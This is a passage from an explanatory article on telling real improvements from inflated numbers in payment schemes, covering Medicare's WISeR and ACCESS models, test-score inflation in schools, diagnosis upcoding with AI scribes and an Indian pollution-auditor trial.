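A randomised trial in Camden, New Jersey, shows how large this effect can be. The Camden Coalition ran a "hotspotting" programme, which gave extra care to the few patients who use hospitals most. Its nurses, social workers and health workers visited patients after they left hospital, coordinated their appointments and helped them apply for social services. Amy Finkelstein and colleagues randomly assigned 800 patients to the programme or to usual care (*Health Care Hotspotting*, 2020). Within 180 days, 62.3 percent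 of the programme's patients were back in hospital, compared with 61.7 percent of the others. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from a fall of 6 percentage points to a rise of almost 8.

Without the control group, the programme would have seemed to cut the admission rate by 38 percentage points. Patients could join only if they had been in hospital in the previous six months, so the starting rate was 100 percent and could only fall. A vendor paid on the before-and-after figure would have collected a large fee for a fall that was just as large in the control group.

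Another common baseline is the cost of people who were offered a programme and didn't take part. Damon Jones, David Molitor and Julian Reif tested this baseline in the Illinois Workplace Wellness Study, published in 2019. They randomly assigned nearly 5,000 university employees to be offered a programme of health screening and wellness activities or no programme. Employees who took part had lower medical costs and healthier habits in the year before it began, so comparing them with those who didn't would have shown a saving even if the programme did nothing. When the researchers compared everyone who received the offer with everyone who didn't, they found no significant effect on medical spending after more than two years. Their confidence intervals ruled out 84 percent of earlier estimates of such programmes' effects on medical spending and absence from work.

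Neither programme relied on AI, but a vendor selling AI-supported care could use either baseline. Recruiting employees who are already healthy is much easier than improving the health of unhealthy ones.

### WISeR pays reviewers a share of spending averted

Since January 2026, the US government has paid private technology companies a share of savings on a large scale under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The model covers patients in traditional Medicare in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors there can ask for approval before providing certain services, including steroid injections for back pain, some nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. If they don't ask, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. The companies use AI to help with these reviews, but a human clinician must review every refusal.

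CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) explains how the companies earn their money. In simplified form,

$$\text{fee} = \text{share} \times D \times \bar{P} \times (1 - d) \times q$$

Here $D$ is the number of refused requests that never led to a paid claim. $\bar{P}$ is the average amount Medicare paid on claims for that service in the region over the previous 12 months, adjusted to current prices. The discount $d$ is the share of such claims that Medicare's ordinary contractors were already refusing as medically unnecessary, and $q$ adjusts for quality.

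This baseline is much better than last year's spending. If the old contractors refused 3 percent of claims, CMS takes 3 percent off the savings. The price adjustment matters because skin substitutes account for the vast majority of spending on the services under review, and rising prices drove most of the growth, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*. CMS changed how it pays for skin substitutes nationwide at the same time. If the formula used old prices, the companies could be paid for a price cut they didn't cause.

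The companies report their own decisions, delays and reversals to CMS, but Medicare's claims system shows whether a claim was eventually paid. If a company repeatedly refuses the same service for the same patient and doctor within 120 days, CMS pays it only once. CMS can hold the payment for up to a year if the doctor resubmits the request, and it takes the money back if the doctor provides the service anyway and wins an appeal.

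The weakness is in $D$. A refused request counts as a saving whether the treatment was unnecessary or the doctor gave up on getting a necessary one approved. The same problem arises when a customer leaves a chat without replying. A company that refused requests at random would earn nothing on the refusals that doctors successfully challenged, and a full fee on the rest. The formula also doesn't subtract the cost of substitutes, such as surgery or more pain medication. CMS says it may monitor these as a sign of poor care, but they would affect the fee only through $q$, if at all.

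That adjustment is small. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records of the programme and published about 1,000 pages of them. According to EFF, the reporting guide for the companies shows that low quality scores reduce payments by 5 to 10 percent. A company that increased its lasting refusals by more than about 11 percent would earn more even after the largest cut. Besides cutting payments, CMS can demand corrective action when its audits find too many wrong decisions.

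The first months of the Medicare trial went badly. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters in which CMS challenged four of the six companies. The New Jersey company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, though it was supposed to decide within three. CMS told the Washington company that its "denial patterns" raised questions. The companies that replied mostly blamed the rushed start. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval. In *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous".

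EFF also found that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. That total doesn't show how many of the refusals were wrong, but the Texas figures are more informative. According to Healthcare Dive, EFF's lawsuit cited a *Washington Post* report that 62 percent of requests there were approved at first and 84 percent after a person reviewed them. More than half of the requests not approved at first were therefore approved later. The company earns nothing from refusing those requests, but the patients still have to wait longer for approval.

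### Use fell, but nobody knows whether the care was needed

The best evidence on WISeR so far is a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett in *JAMA* (October 2026). It uses electronic health records to compare service use in the six states with use elsewhere during the first six months. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports the raw changes.

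| Services | Six WISeR states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections for back pain | −7% | +14% |
| Other services under review | −22% | −4% |
| Services CMS planned to review but didn't | −2% | +5% |

The study estimated a fall relative to other states of about 15 percent for the injections and about 20 percent for the other reviewed services. The data include patients who aren't in Medicare, so the effect on the patients under review was probably larger.

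Regression to the mean probably explains little of the sudden fall in the reviewed services, which is hard to explain without the reviews. Levin-Scherz notes that the six states had long had high rates of these procedures, so some regression is possible. But a whole state's rate varies much less by chance than one patient's costs do, and the services that CMS left out of the reviews showed no statistically significant change.

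It is less clear how to interpret the fall, which faded between the first and second quarters. Doctors may have learned what to write in their requests, or patients whose treatment was delayed in the winter may have had it in the spring. The second explanation fits the backlogs. The company in Ohio told CMS it would approve every request until its software was ready, so any early fall there would have come from paperwork or from doctors not submitting requests, and the company would have earned nothing for it.

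The study confirms that WISeR reduces use, which is roughly what CMS pays for. But the researchers can't tell whether the missing care was wasteful, as the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* also points out, so it's unclear whether WISeR meets CMS's goal of reducing waste.

It also doesn't show that sharing the savings was necessary. CMS supports the case for WISeR with its earlier reviews, in which the reviewers received no share of the savings. After CMS began requiring approval for five outpatient procedures, half-yearly spending on them dropped by almost a third, from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023. This before-and-after comparison has the weaknesses described above. A separate evaluation of reviews for repeated ambulance journeys found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. WISeR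 introduced the reviews and the new way of paying for them at the same time, so separating their effects would take a trial that varies each one independently.

Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which gives them a reason to do more. Supporters of paying the vendor a share can argue that a reviewer with the opposite incentive might balance this. Health economists writing for the USC Schaeffer Center thought the pilot could save Medicare money. But opposite biases don't necessarily produce correct decisions. A doctor with a strong financial interest may persist through several refusals, while one whose patient badly needs the treatment may not have the staff to do so.

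### ACCESS pays for patients who reach health targets

The second government model pays for improved health instead of reduced care. Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions, or ACCESS, began in July 2026 and is due to run for ten years. Participating organisations treat traditional Medicare patients with conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain or depression, using technology such as connected blood pressure cuffs, treatment apps and AI-guided exercise. CMS (2025) presented the model as a way to fix payment rules that had not kept pace with this kind of care.

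CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* sets a fixed yearly payment per patient. CMS pays up to half during the year and withholds the rest until it has seen the results. Each patient's targets depend on where the patient started. For high blood pressure, the patient must lower the systolic reading (the higher of the two numbers) by 10 points or finish below about 130. A patient counts as a success only by meeting every required target. For the heart and metabolic conditions, the targets also cover cholesterol, weight and blood sugar.

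In the first year, an organisation earns the full payment if at least half of its completed patient-years are successes. If 40 percent are successes, it earns 80 percent of the payment. The reduction for missed targets is capped at half, so an organisation with no successes would still keep half of the payment, although CMS could end its agreement. CMS can also cut the payment by up to a quarter if too many patients receive similar care elsewhere, but it applies only the larger of the two cuts.

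The organisation reports the measurements that determine its own payment, so CMS has written strict rules for some of them. An approved cuff must send blood pressure readings automatically, and each submission must average at least three readings. Blood sugar results must come from accredited laboratories or approved devices. CMS can check device logs and take back money if an organisation can't support its figures. Other measures are easier to influence, because patients may report their weight from a home scale, and the targets for pain, depression and anxiety rely on questionnaires. A payer could give these measures less weight, but under ACCESS a missed weight target counts as much as a missed laboratory target.

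Accurate measurements don't solve the baseline problem. People tend to seek help for pain or depression when it is at its worst, so many would score better a year later without any treatment. The blood pressure target has a similar weakness for patients who start just above it. Suppose a patient's usual systolic pressure is 131 and each submitted average varies around that with a standard deviation of 8 points. Without treatment, the final average would be below 130 about 45 percent of the time. Having to meet every target at once makes success by luck less common, but an organisation could still gain by recruiting patients who narrowly miss one target and comfortably meet the others.

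The organisation could also gain when patients leave, because CMS counts only completed periods. Suppose 100 patients join and 40 meet their targets, so the organisation earns 80 percent of the full payment. If 20 of the other 60 had dropped out, the rate would be 40 out of 80, or half, and the organisation would earn the full amount for each patient who stayed. The organisation stops earning money for each patient who leaves, which reduces this incentive, and CMS allows it to remove patients only for specific reasons. But one of those reasons is losing contact with a patient despite genuine efforts, and patients who are doing badly may be more likely to stop answering messages.

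Professional bodies have welcomed the model's aims. In the American Medical Association's *New voluntary CMS pay model encourages use of health tech*, the association's chief executive called the model an important step. Family doctors were more cautious, and a representative said in AAFP's *CMS announces tech-driven alternative payment model* that they needed clarity about its methods and tools. The first 12-month periods don't end until July 2027, so there are no results yet.

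Unlike WISeR, ACCESS has a randomised control group. For every nine eligible patients assigned to the programme, one is assigned to the control group, which keeps its usual Medicare benefits but can't join for a year. With so few controls, the confidence interval around any estimated effect will be about two-thirds wider than if the same patients were split evenly. The evaluation will use Medicare claims and surveys to compare costs, use of care and outcomes. Claims rarely include blood pressure readings, so comparing the two groups' costs may be easier than finding out whether control patients met the same targets. Payments don't depend on this comparison, so CMS could pay most of the organisations in full and later learn that patients in ACCESS did no better than the control group.

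## Which tests separate a real gain from an inflated number?

The control group in ACCESS should eventually show whether patients did better than they would have without the programme. Most organisations that report a measured benefit have no control group. Like the payer in the invented kidney clinic, an evaluator who sees only the count $R$ cannot tell whether a rise comes from more illness, fuller records, false records or a different set of patients.

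Six tests help because each adds evidence that the count doesn't contain. Four mostly use existing data. Blind re-measurement requires going back to the patients or the raw records, and a trial of both the tool and the payment has to start before either is in place.

### An audit measure

If an audit measure that doesn't affect anyone's pay rises along with the reported number, the gain is probably real. If only the reported number rises, much of the increase is probably inflation. Researchers have compared blood tests with Medicare diagnoses in this way, and new questions serve the same purpose for AI benchmarks. The longest experience with the method comes from American schools.

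In the 1990s Texas pupils had to pass a state test to graduate, and the scores counted in evaluations of teachers and principals and sometimes affected their pay. Samples of pupils also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that reports no scores for individual schools, so a teacher gains little by preparing a class for it. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the two. Between 1994 and 1998 fourth-graders' reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, roughly in line with the rest of the country. Even for white pupils, who had the smallest gain on the state test, the NAEP gain was only about 40 percent as large.

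In fourth-grade mathematics, however, Texas's NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations over four years, far more than nationally, and scores on the state's own test rose even more. So the gain in mathematics was real, but the state test overstated it. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* contrasts this study with another from the same research institute, published shortly before, that celebrated Texas's NAEP results. Both studies can be right, since a state can do well on NAEP and still exaggerate its progress on its own test.

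Defenders of a state test usually say that it covers the skills in the state's curriculum, while a national test may leave out some of what pupils have learned. After finding considerable inflation in several states, Jacob compared the Texas tests question by question in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* to test this explanation. Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, argues that matching a test to the curriculum isn't enough to prevent inflation, because teachers can still prepare pupils for the particular test.

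*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) uses a design that avoids most of the argument about skills. A large, poor urban district had replaced its commercial achievement test after 1986. Four years later, the researchers gave the old test again to randomly chosen third-grade classes. The scores below are in school years, so 0.1 is a month of schooling, and 3.7 was the national midpoint for that time of year.

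| Third-grade mathematics | Median school's score |
|---|---|
| 1986, old test, while the district still used it | 4.25 |
| 1987, new test, first year | 3.7 |
| 1990, new test | 4.3 |
| 1990, old test, given again by the researchers | 3.83 |

The official scores fell when the test changed and had recovered by 1990, but on the old test pupils were four months behind their predecessors. It seems more likely that schools had prepared pupils for the old test in 1986 and the new one in 1990 than that mathematics teaching got worse. Both were ordinary multiple-choice tests, and the district could hardly call the old one irrelevant after having relied on it.

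Pupils might also try less hard on a test that doesn't count. To check, the researchers gave a second version of the new test to about 136 pupils, who scored 4.8 in mathematics, compared with 4.9 on the official version. The reading results were less clear. The median school did about as well on the old test as on the new one in 1990, although its scores on the old test had fallen since 1986.

An audit measure can also be too noisy to detect inflation. The most recent comparison, *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), matched 628 two-year changes in state scores with changes on NAEP between 2009 and 2024, leaving out the pandemic years. State scores rose faster than NAEP scores by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. But a single state's two-year change on NAEP is typically off by nearly as much, mostly because NAEP tests only a sample of pupils. An evaluator would therefore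 have to average many states or wait longer than two years to detect inflation of the usual size. The researchers also say the gap is consistent with either inflation or state tests being better matched than NAEP to what schools teach.

Another option is to hide audit questions inside the test that counts, so that pupils try equally hard on all the questions. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* reports the first three trials, on mathematics tests where researchers had already documented inflation. The audit questions often worked as intended. An insurer could similarly have its coding software record a few conditions that don't affect payment.

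### Consequences that should follow

A real illness has effects that a false entry in a record doesn't, such as more deaths, abnormal laboratory results or a need for treatment. The comparison of anaemia diagnoses with transfusions was a rough test for such effects. *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to estimate the share of diagnoses that are false.

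Suppose that in traditional Medicare 12 percent of people with a certain diagnosis die within a year, against 2 percent of similar people without it. In a private plan, 8 percent of members with the diagnosis die, and 2 percent of those without. If true cases are equally deadly in both programmes, the plan's 8 percent must be a mixture of true cases dying at 12 percent and false ones dying at 2 percent. The share of false diagnoses is then

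$$\text{false share} = \frac{\tau' - \tau}{\delta'} = \frac{10 - 6}{10} = 40\%$$

Here $\tau'$ is the diagnosis's effect on deaths in traditional Medicare, and $\tau$ is its apparent effect in the plan, both for people like the members who have the diagnosis on record. $\delta'$ is the effect in traditional Medicare for people like the members who don't have it on record. In this example $\delta'$ equals $\tau'$ because the diagnosis raises everyone's risk by the same 10 points.

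The researchers applied the method to people who switched from traditional Medicare to a private plan, because the earlier diagnoses used to find similar people then came from a programme that gives little reason to exaggerate them. The estimated share of false diagnoses was statistically indistinguishable from zero for two conditions that don't affect payment, and clearly above zero for two that do. One of those two was malnutrition, which CMS later removed from the payment model. For the other, the researchers made separate estimates for five insurers, and two of the estimates were clearly above zero.

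The method needs an outcome strongly linked to the condition. With the example's 1,000 recorded cases, chance alone gives the plan's death rate a standard error of about 0.9 points, which makes the standard error of the false share about 9 points. If the condition raised the death rate by only 1 point, the standard error of the false share would be about 50 points, too large for the estimate to be useful. Zapzalka and colleagues therefore kept only conditions that raised the risk of death by more than 10 points, which excludes most of the conditions plans are paid for.

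A bigger problem is that the method can't tell mild true cases from false ones. If 40 percent of the plan's diagnoses were real early-stage disease that kills nobody within a year, the death rates would be the same as if those diagnoses were false. A plan that treated the disease better would also look as if it had invented cases, because the method accounts for plans that prevent a disease but assumes that the disease is equally deadly everywhere. The two unpaid conditions offer some reassurance, but less than they seem to, because plans have reason to look hard for mild cases of the paid conditions and to ignore mild cases of the others.

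### Places where the number doesn't pay

Comparing paid with unpaid conditions can show whether payment affects a number. An evaluator of an AI scribe could do better by following one clinician who uses the same tool for patients under different payment rules. Suppose a doctor has 500 patients whose plans pay more for recorded illness and 500 whose plans don't. Before the scribe arrives, the doctor records an average of two long-term conditions per patient in both groups. Afterward, the average rises to 2.7 in the first group and 2.3 in the second.

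$$(2.7 - 2.0) - (2.3 - 2.0) = 0.4$$

The scribe processes every conversation the same way, so the rise of 0.3 is a fair estimate of the software's effect without a payment incentive. The remaining 0.4 is probably a response to the money. If both groups had risen by 0.3, payment would be an unlikely explanation. The data are easy to get because the clinic already has a record of each patient's insurer and codes.

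But diagnoses recorded in response to payment aren't necessarily false. The doctor may have asked more questions of the patients whose answers could increase payment and found illnesses they really had, while the same illnesses went unrecorded in the other group. The comparison can also understate inflation. Clinics often use one template for everybody, and a doctor who gets used to accepting the software's suggestions may accept them for all patients. The rise in the unpaid group would then include inflated diagnoses too, so subtracting it would hide some of the inflation.

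Comparing whole regions is a weaker test because regions differ in many other ways. *Who's Gaming the System?* (2024) ranked US states by how strongly their Medicare diagnoses suggested upcoding. States with more for-profit hospitals relative to non-profit ones tended to rank higher, which fits the suspicion that profit drives upcoding. But many of the correlations were not statistically significant, and the paper acknowledges that differences in quality of care could explain the diagnoses instead.

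### Bunching at a threshold

Some payments depend on crossing a threshold. Under ACCESS, for example, a patient with high blood pressure can meet the target by finishing below about 130. If organisations nudge readings below that threshold, a chart of all final readings will show too few just above 130 and too many just below it, whereas natural variation would give a smooth curve.

In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2016) found too few scores just below the pass marks and too many at or just above them in New York City's high school exit exams, which teachers at the pupils' own schools graded. The main pass marks were 55 and 65 out of 100. Suppose a smooth curve predicts 100 pupils at each of the scores 62, 63 and 64, but only 60 pupils have each score, and there are 120 more pupils than expected at 65 or just above. The estimate would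 then be that teachers moved 120 of the 300 pupils, or 40 percent, over the pass mark. Dee and colleagues estimated that teachers had manipulated about 40 percent of the scores most at risk, which amounted to about 6 percent of all core exams between 2004 and 2010.

Schools had long re-scored exams that fell just short. Re-scoring inflates results even when the grader is honest, because it corrects marks that were too low but not marks that were too high. Chart reviews that look for missing diagnoses but not for wrong ones have the same bias. When the state ended re-scoring in 2011, manipulation fell by about 80 percent. It disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools took over the grading.

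Bunching doesn't show why people manipulate scores. In New York, manipulation was about as common before the city and federal accountability systems existed as after, and about as common in schools that faced sanctions as in schools that didn't. Dee and colleagues concluded that teachers were largely trying to help their pupils. An evaluator who compared only schools with and without sanctions would have found little difference and might have concluded that the scores were sound. In Chicago, by contrast, Jacob and Levitt estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms each year, and that small changes in incentives strongly affected how often they cheated.

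The New York exams also show how the previous kind of test can mislead if it checks the wrong consequence. Scores determined who could graduate, and inflating a score past the pass mark raised a pupil's chance of graduating by 21.9 percentage points. Graduation rates would therefore have seemed to confirm the inflated scores. Similarly, a false diagnosis of anaemia might lead a nurse to give the patient iron, and the treatment would then seem to confirm the diagnosis. Laboratory values taken before anyone recorded the diagnosis don't have this problem.

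Real improvement can also cause bunching. A nurse who telephones every patient with a reading of 132 and adjusts the medication will move people to 128, and the chart will look just as suspicious. The test also needs a threshold. In Medicare Advantage, each new condition category adds its own amount to the risk score, so a false one doesn't push the total past a threshold. The test also misses changes that raise scores across the whole range. Dee and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Jacob showing that test pressure led some teachers to narrow their lessons to the tested content, which would raise scores well away from the pass mark too.

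### Blind re-measurement

The most direct test is to measure again and see whether the gain persists, as a real one would. Reviewers recheck the raw records or examine the patients without knowing which diagnoses the AI proposed, which ones affect payment, or whether a case predates the software.

The raw record must predate anything the AI wrote. If an AI scribe drafted the note, a reviewer who compares the billing code with the note is checking one of the software's outputs against another. UnitedHealth's figure of almost 97 percent for its home visits has a similar weakness, because the company's own guidance shaped the charts. For a scribe, the raw record is a recording of the visit, but laboratory results or a fresh examination of the patient are better still.

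Reviewers should also check patients whose records don't show the diagnosis. In the invented kidney clinic, the records showed 190 patients with the disease and 810 without. If reviewers examine 100 of the 190 and 200 of the 810, they will find about 10 wrong diagnoses in the first sample and about 7 missed cases in the second. Scaled up, that gives about 20 wrong diagnoses and 30 missed cases, which match the true numbers. Because 7 is a small number, chance could easily put the estimate of missed cases anywhere from about 12 to 48. Checking only the 190 would have revealed the overstatement but not the missed cases.

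Reviewers make mistakes too, so one test is to calculate how many mistakes would change the conclusion. In the Blue Cross audit of anaemia in new mothers, reviewers accepted fewer than 20 percent of the diagnoses. If half of all the diagnoses were right, the reviewers must have rejected at least 60 percent of the true cases. That is possible if their criteria were very strict, so the missing detail about the criteria matters.

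Decoys make it easier to tell whether reviewers are blind. Reardon, Ho and Min needed to know which states had changed their tests, and suspected those with the largest gaps between state scores and NAEP. They worried they would search harder through a suspicious state's documents, so they mixed in decoys with tiny gaps and reviewed everything without knowing which was which. They found documents confirming a changed test in a few cases, none of them decoys. An auditor of medical coding AI could mix in charts from before the software arrived and charts with diagnoses that don't increase payment.

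### Randomising both the tool and the payment

Blind re-measurement shows how many records are wrong, but not whether the software or the payment incentive caused the errors. A trial can separate the two causes by assigning both at random. The scribe trials so far have randomised only the software.

A hypothetical trial has four groups of 1,000 patients, each with 200 true cases of a disease. Clinicians in the first group have neither the AI nor any payment for diagnoses. Those in the second have only the AI, those in the third have only the payment, and those in the fourth have both. Blinded reviewers then check every patient.

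| | Neither | AI only | Payment only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct codes | 120 | 163 | 142 | 180 |
| False codes | 0 | 2 | 8 | 30 |
| All codes | 120 | 165 | 150 | 210 |
| True cases not recorded | 80 | 37 | 58 | 20 |
| False codes as a share of all codes | 0% | 1% | 5% | 14% |

The AI adds 43 correct codes and 2 false ones without payment, and 38 correct and 22 false with payment, so the false share of added codes rises from 4 percent to 37 percent. The vendor could report only that its software raises recorded disease by 38 percent in unpaid clinics and 40 percent in paid ones, and a reader would think that payment made no difference.

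The AI alone produces 2 false codes and the payment alone produces 8, but together they produce 30, so 20 arise only from the combination. One plausible reason is that the AI suggests many doubtful diagnoses, which clinicians mostly reject when nothing depends on them and often accept when each one pays. An accuracy test in an unpaid setting would correctly find that about 1 percent of codes are false, but would badly underestimate the problem in a paying clinic.

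The AI produced slightly fewer correct codes in the paid setting because payment had already led clinicians to record 22 of the 80 missing cases, leaving fewer to find. It found 38 of the remaining 58, or 66 percent, compared with 43 of 80, or 54 percent, in the unpaid setting, so the smaller number doesn't mean that payment made the AI worse at finding disease.

Comparing the two groups that have the AI is more useful to the payer. Adding the payment brings in 17 more correct codes and 28 more false ones. A payer that mainly wants complete records might decide that the extra correct codes don't justify the extra false ones, and that the AI provides most of the benefit without any payment per diagnosis. A payer that thinks a missed case is much worse than a false one might disagree.

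A trial this size would give a fairly firm answer about the false codes, since the 20 extra ones have a 95 percent interval of roughly 8 to 32. The difference of −5 in correct codes has an interval of roughly −28 to 18, so it could easily be chance. Both intervals would be wider in practice, because a trial would assign whole clinics or clinicians, whose patients tend to resemble one another. Without the blind reviewers, the trial would yield only the totals of 120, 165, 150 and 210. Readers could tell from these that the AI adds 45 codes without payment and 60 with it, but not which of those codes are correct.

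Paying people for results does not always lead them to inflate the numbers. Dee and colleagues report that in a randomised experiment, paying New York high school teachers for better results, mostly exam pass rates, had no effect on score manipulation. They also cite an Israeli programme in which bonuses led teachers to work harder without manipulating scores more. Either people inflate numbers less readily than economists fear, or the teachers willing to manipulate scores were already doing so.

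A trial, especially a short one, may also understate the effect of payment. Clinicians who know that researchers are checking every record will probably be more careful than usual, a clinic may take a year or two to learn which suggestions pay, and colleagues in different groups talk to each other.

### What each test detects

The table sets the six tests against the four ways for a number to rise.

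| Test | The thing itself changed | Completeness effect | Overstatement | Different people counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit measure | Yes, if both measures cover the same thing | Not separately from overstatement | Not separately from the completeness effect | Only if both measures cover the same fixed group |
| Consequences | Yes, with a strong consequence | Poorly, because mild true cases look false | Yes, if true cases are equally severe | No |
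| Places where the number doesn't pay | No | Only the part that payment causes, mixed with overstatement | Only the part that payment causes, mixed with the completeness effect | No |
| Bunching | No | No | Only near the threshold, and real effort can look the same | No |
| Blind re-measurement | Yes, if done before and after | Yes, if reviewers also check people without the diagnosis | Yes | Only if reviewers include people who left the count |
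| Randomising tool and payment | Yes, with an independent outcome | Yes, with blind re-measurement | Yes, with blind re-measurement | Yes, if the analysis keeps everyone originally assigned |

The easier tests overlap less than they seem to, so running several is worthwhile. If an audit measure shows no increase in disease to match a rise in diagnoses, and the rise occurs only where diagnoses increase payment, then payment is probably the cause. The extra diagnoses could still be correct, and only checking the patients or their raw records would settle whether they are.

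### When nobody can observe the truth

Often no one will pay for a blind review, or the raw records no longer exist. An evaluator can still state the largest and smallest amount of inflation that the evidence allows. If $R$ is the number of recorded cases, $T$ the largest plausible number of true cases, and $C$ the number of recorded cases that independent evidence confirms, then the number of false records $F$ satisfies

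$$\max(0,\; R - T) \;\le\; F \;\le\; R - C$$

Suppose the evaluator starts with only a count of 210 recorded cases in the group with both the AI and the payment. A survey based on blood tests suggests that at most 200 people in the group have the disease, so at least 10 records are false. Laboratory results from before the diagnosis confirm 140 of the cases. The other 70 patients never had the test and may or may not have the disease, so between 10 and 70 records are false.

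If the 120 cases recorded in the group with neither were all correct, between 20 and 80 of the 90 extra records are correct. This range is wide, but it is much more useful than either end alone. A vendor would naturally quote the 80 and an insurer the 20, and each could say its figure was consistent with the evidence. The evaluator should report both, with the assumption behind each. The lower limit of 10 false records depends on the survey being right about this population, and the upper limit of 70 depends on the laboratory results being accurate.

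Sometimes a bound on the gain is enough. A payer that would keep the software as long as it added at least 15 correct diagnoses doesn't need to know whether it added 20 or 80. A payer that requires at least 50 needs a narrower range, and can pay blind reviewers to check a random sample of the records. If they examined 100 of the 210 recorded patients and found 14 without the disease, there would probably be about 18 to 46 false records in total and 44 to 72 extra correct diagnoses.

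## Who should hold the data and check the claim?

Reviewers who know a client can drop them have a reason to find what the client hopes for, even if they can't tell which records affect payment. So it matters who picks the reviewers, who pays them and who keeps the records they read. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment with polluting factories in India.

### Factories that chose their own auditors

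Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The rules barred an audit firm from inspecting the same plant more than three years in a row and let the state withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed a false report. But plants could shop around for a lenient auditor, and the regulator trusted the reports so little that it only skimmed most of them.

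Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial on 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000, which was often less than the cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors had probably never taken them.
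- Engineers from independent colleges measured again, unannounced, for a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29 percent of audits, and many of the false readings were just below it. Under the new one, auditors were 80 percent less likely to do this. The old reports were especially misleading for particulates. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit, when 59 percent did, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues.

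Emissions also fell. The researchers took their own readings at the plants about six months after the last audits and found emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator keeps its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. Honest auditors reported higher readings, so someone who read only the audit reports might have concluded that the reform made the plants dirtier.

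Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the results held when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself. The same firms reported differently when their income no longer depended on the plant, which suggests that the old system didn't simply attract dishonest auditors.

The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Re-checking does little if a plant can still rehire a lenient auditor, and random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the work. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the regulator approved the changes and had staff on the study team. The same reform might work less well under a regulator that didn't want the truth.

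Much of the evidence on coding in American health care comes from sources that are weak by the standard of this trial. For example, the Blue Cross insurer that rejected most of the anaemia diagnoses in its chart audit stood to save money by rejecting them.

### Why it matters whether Medicare extrapolates

Medicare picks the reviewers when it audits Medicare Advantage plans. In a risk adjustment data validation (RADV) audit, CMS samples a plan's members and asks the plan for medical records to support the condition categories that raised its payments. CMS's coders read the records, and the plan has to repay what it received for any category that no record supports. The plan still holds the records and decides which ones to send. That is defensible, since one good record is enough to support a diagnosis. But unlike blind re-measurement, this check can't catch a false diagnosis that a clinician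 wrote into the chart.

The size of the repayment depends on whether CMS extrapolates, which means applying the error rate in the sample to all of the plan's members. Suppose 5,000 of a plan's 100,000 members have a false code worth $3,400 a year, so the plan gains $17 million. An audit of 200 members will find about 10 false codes. If the plan repays only those, it repays about $34,000 and keeps 99.8 percent of the gain. If CMS extrapolates, it applies the 5 percent error rate to all 100,000 members, and the plan repays about $17 million.

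Extrapolation from a small sample is imprecise, because each false code the auditors find stands for 500 members and $1.7 million. If they found 7 instead of 10, the bill would be about $5 million lower. To protect plans from an unlucky sample, CMS proposed in 2012 to collect only the lower end of a 99 percent confidence interval, which in this example is about $3.5 million. With a sample of 2,000 members, the lower end would be about $12.7 million, so reading 1,800 more members' charts would bring in about $9 million more.

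CMS issued a rule in 2023 that allowed it to extrapolate from payment year 2018 onwards. Humana sued, and in September 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down in *Humana v. Becerra*. The judge found that CMS had changed its justification between the proposed and final versions without giving insurers a chance to comment. CMS appealed. The ruling was about procedure, so CMS could still extrapolate under a properly made rule, but it can't rely on the 2023 one unless it wins the appeal.

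The justification that changed concerned an old complaint from insurers, which is partly sound. CMS estimates the price of each condition from traditional Medicare's records, which contain false codes too. Suppose 10 percent of the people recorded there as having a condition don't have it and cost no more than anyone else. If the estimated price is $3,400, a real case costs about $3,780. A plan with 10,000 recorded cases, 1,000 of them false, would receive $34 million, which is what its 9,000 real cases cost. If CMS took back $3.4 million for the false codes, it would underpay the plan.

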